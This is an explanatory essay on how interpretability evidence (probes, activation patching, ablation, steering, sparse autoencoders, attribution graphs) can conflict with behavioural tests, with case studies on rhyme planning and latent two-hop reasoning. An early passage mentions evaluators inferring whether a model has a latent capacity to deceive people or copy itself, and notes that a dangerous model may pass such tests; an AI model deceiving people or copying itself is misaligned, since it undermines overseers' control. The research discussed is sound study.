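# Conflicts between interpretability evidence and behavioural tests of what AI models think

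## Behavioural and internal evidence, and what it means for them to conflict

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Researchers who want to know what such a model knows, plans or believes have two kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence consists of the model's answers to chosen inputs, its pattern of errors, and how both change when the prompt changes. Internal evidence is what researchers measure or change in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Most studies of machine cognition rely on behavioural evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes evidence about what models causally use internally as the strongest available, but scarce.

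Behavioural and internal evidence about the same model have sometimes conflicted. For example, a model can fail a test of some ability even though its activations contain the right answer, or a classifier can detect a belief in the activations that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on. These conflicts matter in practice because safety evaluators infer hidden abilities from tests. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) describes how organisations such as METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, try to infer from a model's behaviour in a test whether it has a latent capacity to deceive people or copy itself. If that inference is wrong, a dangerous model may pass or a harmless one may fail.

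### How a model completes a sentence

A competent model completes the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Short common words usually make one token each, but one model of the Llama family needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention first adds information from earlier positions, but not later ones, to the vector at each position. A small network then reworks each vector separately. The vector at a given layer and position, for a given input, is called an activation. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary.

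In a forward pass, the model runs through all its layers once and predicts the next token. To write a longer answer, it adds that token to the text and runs again.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the prediction depends only on the last layer's vector at the last token, so the model must have moved all the relevant information there. In the example, the information it needs about France has to travel from the position of "France" to the position of "is". Anyone searching for a piece of information therefore has to pick a layer and a position, and not finding it in one place is only weak evidence that it is missing from the others.

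### Five methods on one prompt

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. A researcher might run the model on "The capital of X is" for a hundred countries, record the activation at "is" in some middle layer, and train the probe to predict which continent X lies on. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines a probe as a function g: h(D) → P(Z), where h(D) is the set of activations that the inputs of a task D produce, and P(Z) is the set of probability distributions over the possible labels Z, in this case the continents. If the probe does well, the continent is decodable from that layer. A harder test uses held-out examples of a kind that the training did not include, such as sentences about currencies.

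Probes only observe activations, whereas activation patching intervenes by replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another. The method takes three forward passes. The researcher first runs "The capital of Italy is" and saves the activations, then runs "The capital of France is" and notes the answer, "Paris". In the third pass, the researcher runs the France prompt again but overwrites the activation at "France", in one layer, with the one saved at "Italy". If the answer changes to "Rome", that activation was sufficient to carry the country in this context. If it stays "Paris", the information that mattered was elsewhere. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, an activation taken from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower makes a model place the Colosseum in Paris.

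What a patch tests depends on which prompt supplies the activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian translation shows where the model tracks the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher removes a component, usually by setting it to zero, and checks what the model can no longer do. If the model stops answering "Paris" when a group of neurons is set to zero, the answer depended on those neurons. But individual neurons often carry information about several concepts, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, so an ablation can damage much more than its target.

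Steering pushes the output in a chosen direction. One method is to take the average activation on sentences about Italy, subtract the average on sentences about France, and add the resulting vector to the activations while the model reads the France prompt. Adding a large enough multiple of the vector may change the answer to "Rome". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) treats such a vector as a control handle, meaning that it changes the output but the model may not use the same direction without steering.

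For all of these methods the researcher decides beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without that decision. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active features out of many. In a standard version, training minimises

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

where a is the activation, φ(a) is the list of feature strengths, and ψ rebuilds the activation from that list. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second, with weight λ, penalises the use of many features. Suppose one feature becomes active on "France", "Marseille" and "the French senate". A person or another model then gives it a feature label, a short description such as "France", and researchers can ablate or raise the feature to see what happens. Joshi and colleagues warn that quite different sets of features can score about equally well on this objective,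 so a good score does not make any one set the model's own.

### Two inferences and what they leave out

The usual argument from behaviour, in its negative form, runs as follows.

1. The model fails task T.
2. Task T requires capacity C.
3. Therefore the model lacks C.

If test T requires C, then passing T shows that the model has C. Inferring from a failure that the model lacks C is invalid without the unstated premise that nothing except a lack of C would make the model fail under these test conditions.

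The positive form (the model passes, so it has C) is valid, but its weak point is the second step, which requires that the actual test items, rather than the task the designers had in mind, be impossible to solve without C. This premise is false if the model has memorised the answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, cautions that results on a finite test set do not guarantee what mechanism produced them. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the more abstract the inference from a score, the stronger the conditions it has to meet. For example, passing a quiz on capitals is decent evidence that a model can name capitals but poor evidence that it understands geography.

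Some critics would give behaviour no weight unless theory supplies a reason to expect the capacity being tested, such as evidence that the system connects words to the things they refer to. Rushing restates this rule in terms of probabilities and finds that it absurdly makes failure on a behavioural test count in favour of the theoretical feature that is supposed to help produce success. It is sounder to keep behavioural evidence and examine the premise that links it to the capacity.

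The argument from internals is shorter.

1. Property P is decodable from the model's activations.
2. Therefore the model represents P and uses it.

Its unstated premise is that the model also extracts whatever a decoder can. Neuroscientists met the same problem when they began training classifiers on brain scans. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, because researchers rarely know which information a classifier relies on. Part of their evidence comes from two visual areas. Most cells in the area known as MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet classifiers decode motion more reliably from primary visual cortex, so ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would put them in the wrong order.

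Harding sets a stricter standard for saying that activations represent a property. They must carry information about it, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for them to misrepresent the property. The last condition lets a representation explain errors, as when a model answers "Rome" to the France prompt because its activations carried "Italy". A high probe score alone shows only that the first condition is met.

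### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long distinguished performance from competence, because people can fail a test of something they can do. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt the distinction to language models. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or panic and fail despite knowing the material. Researchers who study humans allow for both cases. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers who study language models treat bad performance as evidence that competence is absent, but don't treat good performance as evidence that it is present. They call overlooking other causes of failure "auxiliary oversight",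 and describe three such causes.

A behavioural test may require a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model respects subject–verb agreement. They asked the model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, and it tests agreement without also requiring the separate skill of judging sentences on request.

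A model may also fail for lack of computation, because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers and some problems need more sequential steps than that. Letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) can turn failure into success. Millière and Rathkopf observed the same effect without written reasoning, in an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before it answers. One test sentence described making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, where larger jars were needed because something was too big. The model at first preferred "jars" as the thing that was too big, but with more repetitions it came to prefer the correct answer, "glow sticks".

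Finally, one process in the network can interfere with another. In small models trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), researchers found that a general algorithm had already formed while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums.

One worry is that a determined defender of a model's competence can always blame the test when the model fails. Millière and Rathkopf consider a version of this worry, that a competence so easily disrupted by interference may merely be fragile. They reply that the competent mechanism is separable from whatever disturbs it. This is a good answer for modular addition, because researchers had isolated the mechanism. But hidden competence remains a guess if nobody has isolated a mechanism and no fairer test produces success.

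### Present, used, used generally

Much confusion about internal evidence comes from conflating three increasingly strong claims: that information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, and that the model uses it across the whole range of relevant cases.

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model had picked the wrong one of several candidate answers, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the correct one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) offers an explanation. A probe is fitted to whichever direction in the activations best separates the possible answers, whereas the model's output step uses its own direction. Early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could already tell whether a sentence's subject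 was singular or plural, but the model's predictions did not yet reflect it.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter it inside the model and see whether the output changes as predicted. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives perhaps the clearest demonstration of the gap between information that can be decoded and information that is used. The researchers trained tiny two-layer models to continue strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recently opened one. Probes could decode the nesting depth, the number of brackets still open, from the activations. On the harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet removing the directions that encoded depth did not hurt the models' performance.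 The researchers then blocked only the attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link.

In further experiments, however, Sharma and colleagues found that the depth information does help determine where attention goes. "Not used" therefore means that one intervention had no effect, and a different one may reveal a role for the information. The result is also limited because the models were very small.

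Herrmann and Levinstein count a representation as a belief only if it is uniform, meaning that the same representation, read in the same way, works across different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Patching results rarely show such general use. An experiment on fifty prompts of the form "The capital of X is" supports a claim about those prompts, but it doesn't show whether the same activation matters for "The currency of France is", or whether the model has a second way of producing the answer. Whether a finding carries over to other models is a separate question, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field still lacks settled principles for answering it.

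Published work often blurs these steps. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with what each claim's method could establish. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. That seems fair, because a verb like "encodes" can mean that a probe succeeded or that the model depends on the information, and readers tend to assume the second meaning.

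### Real and apparent contradictions

Two measurements of the same model cannot contradict each other. Conclusions can, and then at least one of the hidden premises is false.

Suppose a weak model completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon", while a probe on the same forward pass decodes "Paris". One researcher concludes that the model answers wrongly, and another that the right answer is decodable. Both are correct. They contradict each other only when their conclusions bear on the same claim. The first researcher might claim that the model contains no information about the French capital. The probe result contradicts this, provided that the probe's own training didn't supply information the model lacks. Or the second might claim that the decoded "Paris" determines what the model answers, and the answer "Lyon" counts against that.

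Internal and behavioural evidence can each overturn conclusions drawn from the other. When a model fails a behavioural test, researchers may find the information it seemed to lack in its activations and show, by patching or steering, that this information can produce the right answer. When a model passes, an ablation may reveal that it relied on a shortcut.

Behavioural tests and interventions can also overturn a reading of the internals. A probe that seems to track the country may only track the word "France". The prompt "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" can distinguish the two, because it refers to France without using the word. Interventions have their own pitfalls. Researchers also measure their effects through the model's outputs, which is one reason some insist that interpretability must be grounded in behaviour.

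A few well-chosen prompts can show that a probe or a feature label has been misread. It takes more evidence to show that a model has a capacity when it fails a behavioural test of that capacity. The researcher has to show that the model contains the relevant information, that it can act on that information, and what kept it from doing so in the test.

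## Planning: does a language model choose words ahead of time?

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on the right sound. A model could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it. A reader can rarely tell from the finished couplet which it did. One argument, based on how models learn, seems to answer the question without looking inside them.

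1. Training scores a language model only on how well it predicts the next token.
2. Therefore, while the model predicts one token, its activations represent no word further on.
3. Therefore the model improvises, and a coherent line is a run of good single choices.

Some of the researchers who later found evidence against this conclusion had expected it to be true. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its team guessed that Claude wrote verse word by word without much forethought. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the team thought Claude would look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

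### What next-token training rewards

The argument breaks at its second step, because the claim about activations does not follow from the claim about training. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show why by writing out what training adjusts. Because attention draws on earlier positions, a model's error late in a text depends partly on what it computed earlier. Let ℓⱼ be the error at position j, and let θᵢ be the model's weights as they act at position i. (The weights are the same everywhere, and the index only records where they act.) Training changes the weights along the gradient

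Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Each prediction concerns a single token, but training also rewards preparation for later ones. The terms with j = i reward computation that helps with the immediate prediction, while the terms with j > i reward computation at one position that lowers the error at a later one, even if it does not help with the immediate prediction.

Wu and colleagues use "pre-caching" to mean computing features at one token because they will help predict later tokens. Under their rival explanation, "breadcrumbs", the model computes features because they help predict the next token, and the same features happen to be useful later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, removing the part of the gradient that adjusts computation at earlier tokens to improve predictions at later ones. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never shaped those activations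 for later use.

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position the model received a random number x. With probability p it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it had to repeat the current number. A small two-layer model can't easily compute ten sines at once, so its best strategy is to compute and store each sine when the number arrives. With p at 0.01, a given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. Ordinary training still produced a model that stored the sines, with an error of 0.096. The myopic model's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

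The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A model with the architecture of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use information from earlier positions scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept nearly all the benefit of context without pre-caching. The gap in loss between normal and myopic training grew with size among the Pythia models, which Wu and colleagues tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. Small models seem to prepare little for later words, but next-token training does not rule out such preparation.

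The breadcrumbs explanation also means that a probe's success at predicting a word several tokens ahead is not enough to show that the model planned that word. The probe may be relying on information the model computed to predict the next token.

### Two conditions for planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) propose that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that word at least two tokens later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning). A successful probe isn't enough by itself to show that a model meets this definition.

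If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict several of its future numbers from a single activation, because the sequence is regular. But the model can add two at each step without representing any number beyond the next one, so the probe's success is not evidence that the model plans ahead.

"The capital of Texas is Austin" is a harder case. A model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" two tokens later, which would satisfy the forward condition. But the only word in between is "is", which the model could predict without representing the capital of Texas, so the representation of Austin probably does nothing to produce that word. The model would then have computed the answer early without planning.

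This is a modest notion of planning. A model that settled on an answer before writing out its reasoning could qualify. It wouldn't need to compare several possible futures, as in the look-ahead that researchers have reported in a chess network.

### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, to continue a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

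To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one output token. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses 30 million features to imitate the small networks in the model's layers. They then ran the prompt through the imitation, with attention patterns fixed to those of the original model, and added correction terms wherever its output differed from the original's. In the graph, each node is an active feature and each edge shows how strongly one feature influences another. The researchers removed the weak nodes and edges and grouped features with similar labels.

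An attribution graph describes an imitation of the model, so it only supplies hypotheses about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested these hypotheses by raising or suppressing features in the original model. They also report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In the graph for "rabbit", features active on the last word of the first line ("it") drive features for the sound of the rhyme, which drive features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for both candidates are active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. They then feed features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit".

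When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the line described the hunger as "a powerful habit", without the comparison. Backward planning predicts this change, while improvisation would not explain why "like" disappeared several words before the rhyme.

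Lindsey and colleagues also varied where they intervened. At each position they tested, they suppressed both candidates and raised a feature for "green" taken from another poem. This changed the final word only at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but still makes sense.

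The 70% figure measures how well the model writes towards a word that researchers have inserted, not how often it picks a word for itself. The suppression experiments provide evidence about the model's own choices, but they cover few poems. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some features or that the model doesn't always plan, but nobody can tell which without a better transcoder.

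A second team at Anthropic tested the same couplet on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two trained networks, one to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Such descriptions sometimes contain false details, so the team tested this one. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference between them. One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd text, so it supports the earlier finding but doesn't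 show that the edit gave the model a complete new plan.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Planning is hard to test with poems because many words can complete a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen therefore designed a task in which the planned word and the word it affects are both known. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", the model has to account for a noun it hasn't written yet.

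They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them were good at producing "a" where it was correct, which is the more common case. But the two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably produced "an" when the noun required it. In a similar task, the smaller models often had the answer but didn't use it in time to choose the right verb. When asked how many dogs remained after some left, models could work out that the answer was one, but wrote "there are 1 dog".

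In the attribution graphs, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and they activated features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero worsened performance on the "an" examples in models that had answered correctly. Multiplying them by five greatly improved performance in models that had failed, including the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on examples that needed "a", which a model can get right by defaulting to "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

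There are two ways to explain this without a plan. The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, through an accidental similarity between two directions in the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen tested the first explanation by raising the features while holding all others fixed, and most of the effect disappeared. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit spread over several tokens. Against this, they point out that models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is hardly a fixed unit. However, when they steered models with the planning features, the models often produced the planned noun but seldom the article. The features contribute to the choice of "an", but they don't control it on their own.

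The mid-sized models' behaviour understates what they contain. They fail a task that requires looking one word ahead, but their activations show that they have part of the mechanism for it, and strengthening that part turns many failures into successes. However, far fewer planning features were active when these models failed than when they succeeded, so it would be too generous to say that they can plan and merely fail to show it.

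Hanna and Ameisen offer a reason why planning should appear late, which partly supports the next-token argument. During training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before its next prediction, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs may face more pressure to plan.

### Rhyming without a chosen word

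A model can also rhyme without any detectable plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", as good a rhyme as Claude's. They then searched its activations for features that met two criteria. The feature had to point to a word the model had not yet written, and suppressing the feature had to change the next token, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word.

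No feature did both. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the end of the line, where they combined with features for the rhyme sound and for compulsion ("had to grab"). The two models thus answered the same prompt equally well but apparently reached their answers in different ways.

The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second value, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Of 60 tasks the model solved, Nainani and colleagues classed 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and the rest fitted neither label. The count of planned tasks may be somewhat too high, because some features that passed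 both criteria promoted one relevant token and nine unrelated ones.

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets and found something between planning and improvisation. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its attribution graphs showed little preparation for the rhyme at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features marking that it was almost over directed the model's attention back to the last word of the first line, which supplied information about the rhyme sound.

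To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme sound at the end of the first line and raised those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning. To look for backward planning, they removed the last word of the lines written under steering and asked the model, still steered, to fill it in. If the model had written those lines to suit the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more easily there than in lines written without steering, but it did equally well in both. The researchers did find hints of planning over short distances, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night".

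*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the position-by-position steering test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering again worked at only one position, but it was the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme word, rather than the line break. Steering randomly chosen features usually had its largest effect there too, though that effect was far weaker. A single peak in such a test may therefore only show where steering changes the output most easily. The peak in Claude 3.5 Haiku is evidence of planning because it lies several words before the rhyme.

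When Jacopin injected a feature for a word at the line break and let a model write the whole line, the word came out as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. These features came from a search for ones that make a model say a particular word, which could miss features that hold a word for later. But replacing the entire activation at the line break, which does not rely on features, changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on how far the Claude result extends, not as a refutation, which is right given how small the models are.

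### Decodable at the line break, but rarely used there

Small models might lack the information at the line break, or have it and not use it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined both possibilities in fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

They trained probes to predict the rhyme word of the second line from activations at various positions. In ordinary prose, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme was on average eight tokens away, the probe at the line break did far better. In the largest model of each family, it also clearly beat a probe placed one token later, after the second line had begun. If information about the rhyme built up steadily as the rhyme approached, the later probe should have done better. The probe evidence alone therefore suggests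 that all three families plan at the line break.

Ma and Rui then patched activations between first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the first line's last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
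| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information the probes had found. Patching a single layer at the line break redirected up to 63% of its rhymes, with the largest effect at layer 33. Patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, as the rhyme information moved to the line break. Five attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, moved most of it. Copying only what those five carried from the last word redirected 57% of the rhymes, while random sets of heads had no effect. The experiment used just five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but they are precise enough to show a difference as large as that between 67% and 2%.

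In the other large models, the rhyme could be decoded at the line break but wasn't used there. The information may have reached the line break because attention collects information from recent words, while the models kept using the original word. Using statistical measures of shared information, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that models keep information about correct continuations they don't go on to write.

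### Does going back to the first line count as planning?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in all 23 open models they tested, from 1 billion parameters upwards. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged the models' activations at the end of the first line. To change a rhyme, they subtracted the original sound's average from the new sound's and added the difference to the activations at a single token. The models then rhymed with the new sound almost as often as they normally rhymed with the original one.

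The two studies' measurements agree where they overlap. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B. Much of the dispute is about what to call the result at the last word. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating representations that encode properties of later words, and a rhyme sound is such a property. Ma and Rui describe the same behaviour as conditioning on the rhyme word.

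Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning, because it would also work on a model that doesn't plan. Suppose the first line ends in "dark" and a researcher replaces that word's activation with one from "night". A model that doesn't choose a rhyme until the end of the second line will then attend to "night" and write "light". In four of Ma and Rui's five worked examples, the successful patch at the last word was in layers 0 to 2. Activations that early have had little chance to encode more than the word itself, so patching them is much like editing the prompt.

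The claim of universal planning in verse therefore depends on the backward condition, which Maar and colleagues tested separately. They took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models supply a new final word. Even without the first line, the models returned to the original rhyme sound more often than chance would predict. The topic could explain part of this, since a couplet about the night makes words like "light" likely whatever the rhyme. But second lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme sound led back to that sound about as often, although their first lines had been written for the old one, so something about the rhyme had shaped the words before it.

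This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning in couplets, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model filled in the last word, so the pressure to rhyme may have hidden any effect of the line's earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed that pressure, which makes their test more sensitive to small effects. They also found that two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information in Gemma2 9B, and that these usually matter only towards the end of the second line. That fits the short-range preparation in phrases like "in the night". The evidence supports the claim that in many models a rhyme sound influences the last few words of a line, but it doesn't show that the models have chosen the rhyming word before the line begins, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

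Maar and colleagues have better evidence for universality outside poetry. They asked questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart", and steered at the question mark from one noun towards the other. In all 23 models the article shifted along with the noun, from "an" towards "a" or the reverse. The answer doesn't appear in the question, so the model can't have copied it from there. But questions answered by "an eye" and "a heart" differ in article as well as noun, so a steering vector built from them could encode the article directly. Hanna and Ameisen's test on "accountant" is less open to that objection because it changed only features tied to the noun, but they ran it on a single family of models.

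## Inference in steps: combining two facts without writing anything down

An inference can depend on something the model never writes, unlike a planned rhyme, which eventually appears in the text. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon connects the question to the answer, but neither mentions him. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon its bridge entity. In general, a two-hop question combines the facts (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃), where each e is an entity and each r a relation. The question gives e₁, r₁ and r₂, the bridge is e₂, and the answer is e₃.

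A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can name Lennon first and then his spouse. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps internally. Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 family models often knew both facts but still failed the combined question. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both single facts.

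The gap is smaller in newer models but has not closed. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, including naming the capital of the country where a park lies. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. It did not shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion models.

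A gap of 39% means that the largest model correctly answered 61% of the questions whose parts it knew. Anyone who concludes from the gap that language models recall facts but do not compose them has to explain those successes in some other way.

### Right answers without the bridge

The obvious explanation for a correct answer is that the model used a shortcut. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It might answer "United States" without working out that the year was 1984, either because the actress and the country often appear in the same texts or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country.

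Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that rules out both shortcuts. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose first and last entities never appeared in the same document. To catch guessing, they removed the identifying part of each question, for example by replacing the actress's name with "the person", and discarded the question if the model still got it right. They also excluded responses in which the model wrote the bridge before the answer. This left 7,232 questions, which they put to 41 models.

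On questions whose single facts it knew, GPT-4o answered 7.6% correctly without writing out its reasoning and 92.8% when it could write it out. Scores were about three times as high on similar questions without the controls. Yang and colleagues also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used. In 85% of them, the first and last entities appeared together somewhere in a public collection of training text, so a model could have taken a shortcut on those questions, though it may still have answered some by combining the facts.

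The overall score of 7.6% combines very different results for different kinds of question. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this university is", but 5.7% when the bridge was a year. Years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, so they largely determine the overall score. The high score for countries rests on at most 166 questions, but it is hard to reconcile with a general inability to combine facts.

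Yang and colleagues could inspect the entire training text of one small model, OLMo 7B. They found 110 questions for which the model learned both single facts and was unlikely to be guessing. At some point in training it answered 13 of these correctly, although the first and last entities had never appeared together in the training text. In 12 of the 13 cases it learned the single facts before it could answer the combined question, as one would expect if it was combining them.

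### Reading John Lennon out of an activation

Behavioural tests can rule out shortcuts, but they don't show where a failed inference goes wrong. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge inside six Llama and Pythia models. They wrote 82,020 two-hop questions from the database Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer from a fragment, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". From the rest, they selected a few hundred that each model answered correctly and a few hundred that it failed despite knowing both facts.

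They used Patchscopes, a method that makes a language model describe an activation in words, to find the bridge. It works as follows for the Imagine question.

1. The model reads the question, and the researchers save its activation at the word "Imagine" in some layer. By this word the model has read everything it needs to identify Lennon.
2. They give the model a second prompt, which lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends in a placeholder, "x".
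3. They overwrite the activation at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue.
4. If the model names and describes John Lennon, they count Lennon as decodable from the saved activation.

The bridge was decodable in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The rate differed little between right and wrong answers. In Llama 3 8B it was 46% for both, and in Pythia 6.9B it was slightly higher for wrong answers. Even the correct final answer was decodable at the last word of the question in 33 to 65% of failures. Taken at face value, these results mean that the models had often completed the first step, and sometimes both, when they gave a wrong answer.

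There are two reasons to be careful with these rates. First, Biran and colleagues tried every combination of source layer and target layer, with three continuations each, and counted an entity as decodable if any continuation produced it. In a model with 32 layers, that makes about 3,000 attempts per question. Second, the reader is also a language model, and its layers process the activation further. An early activation might carry only "performer of Imagine", from which the reader's layers might then infer Lennon. Patchscopes can therefore make the inference appear to happen earlier than it does.

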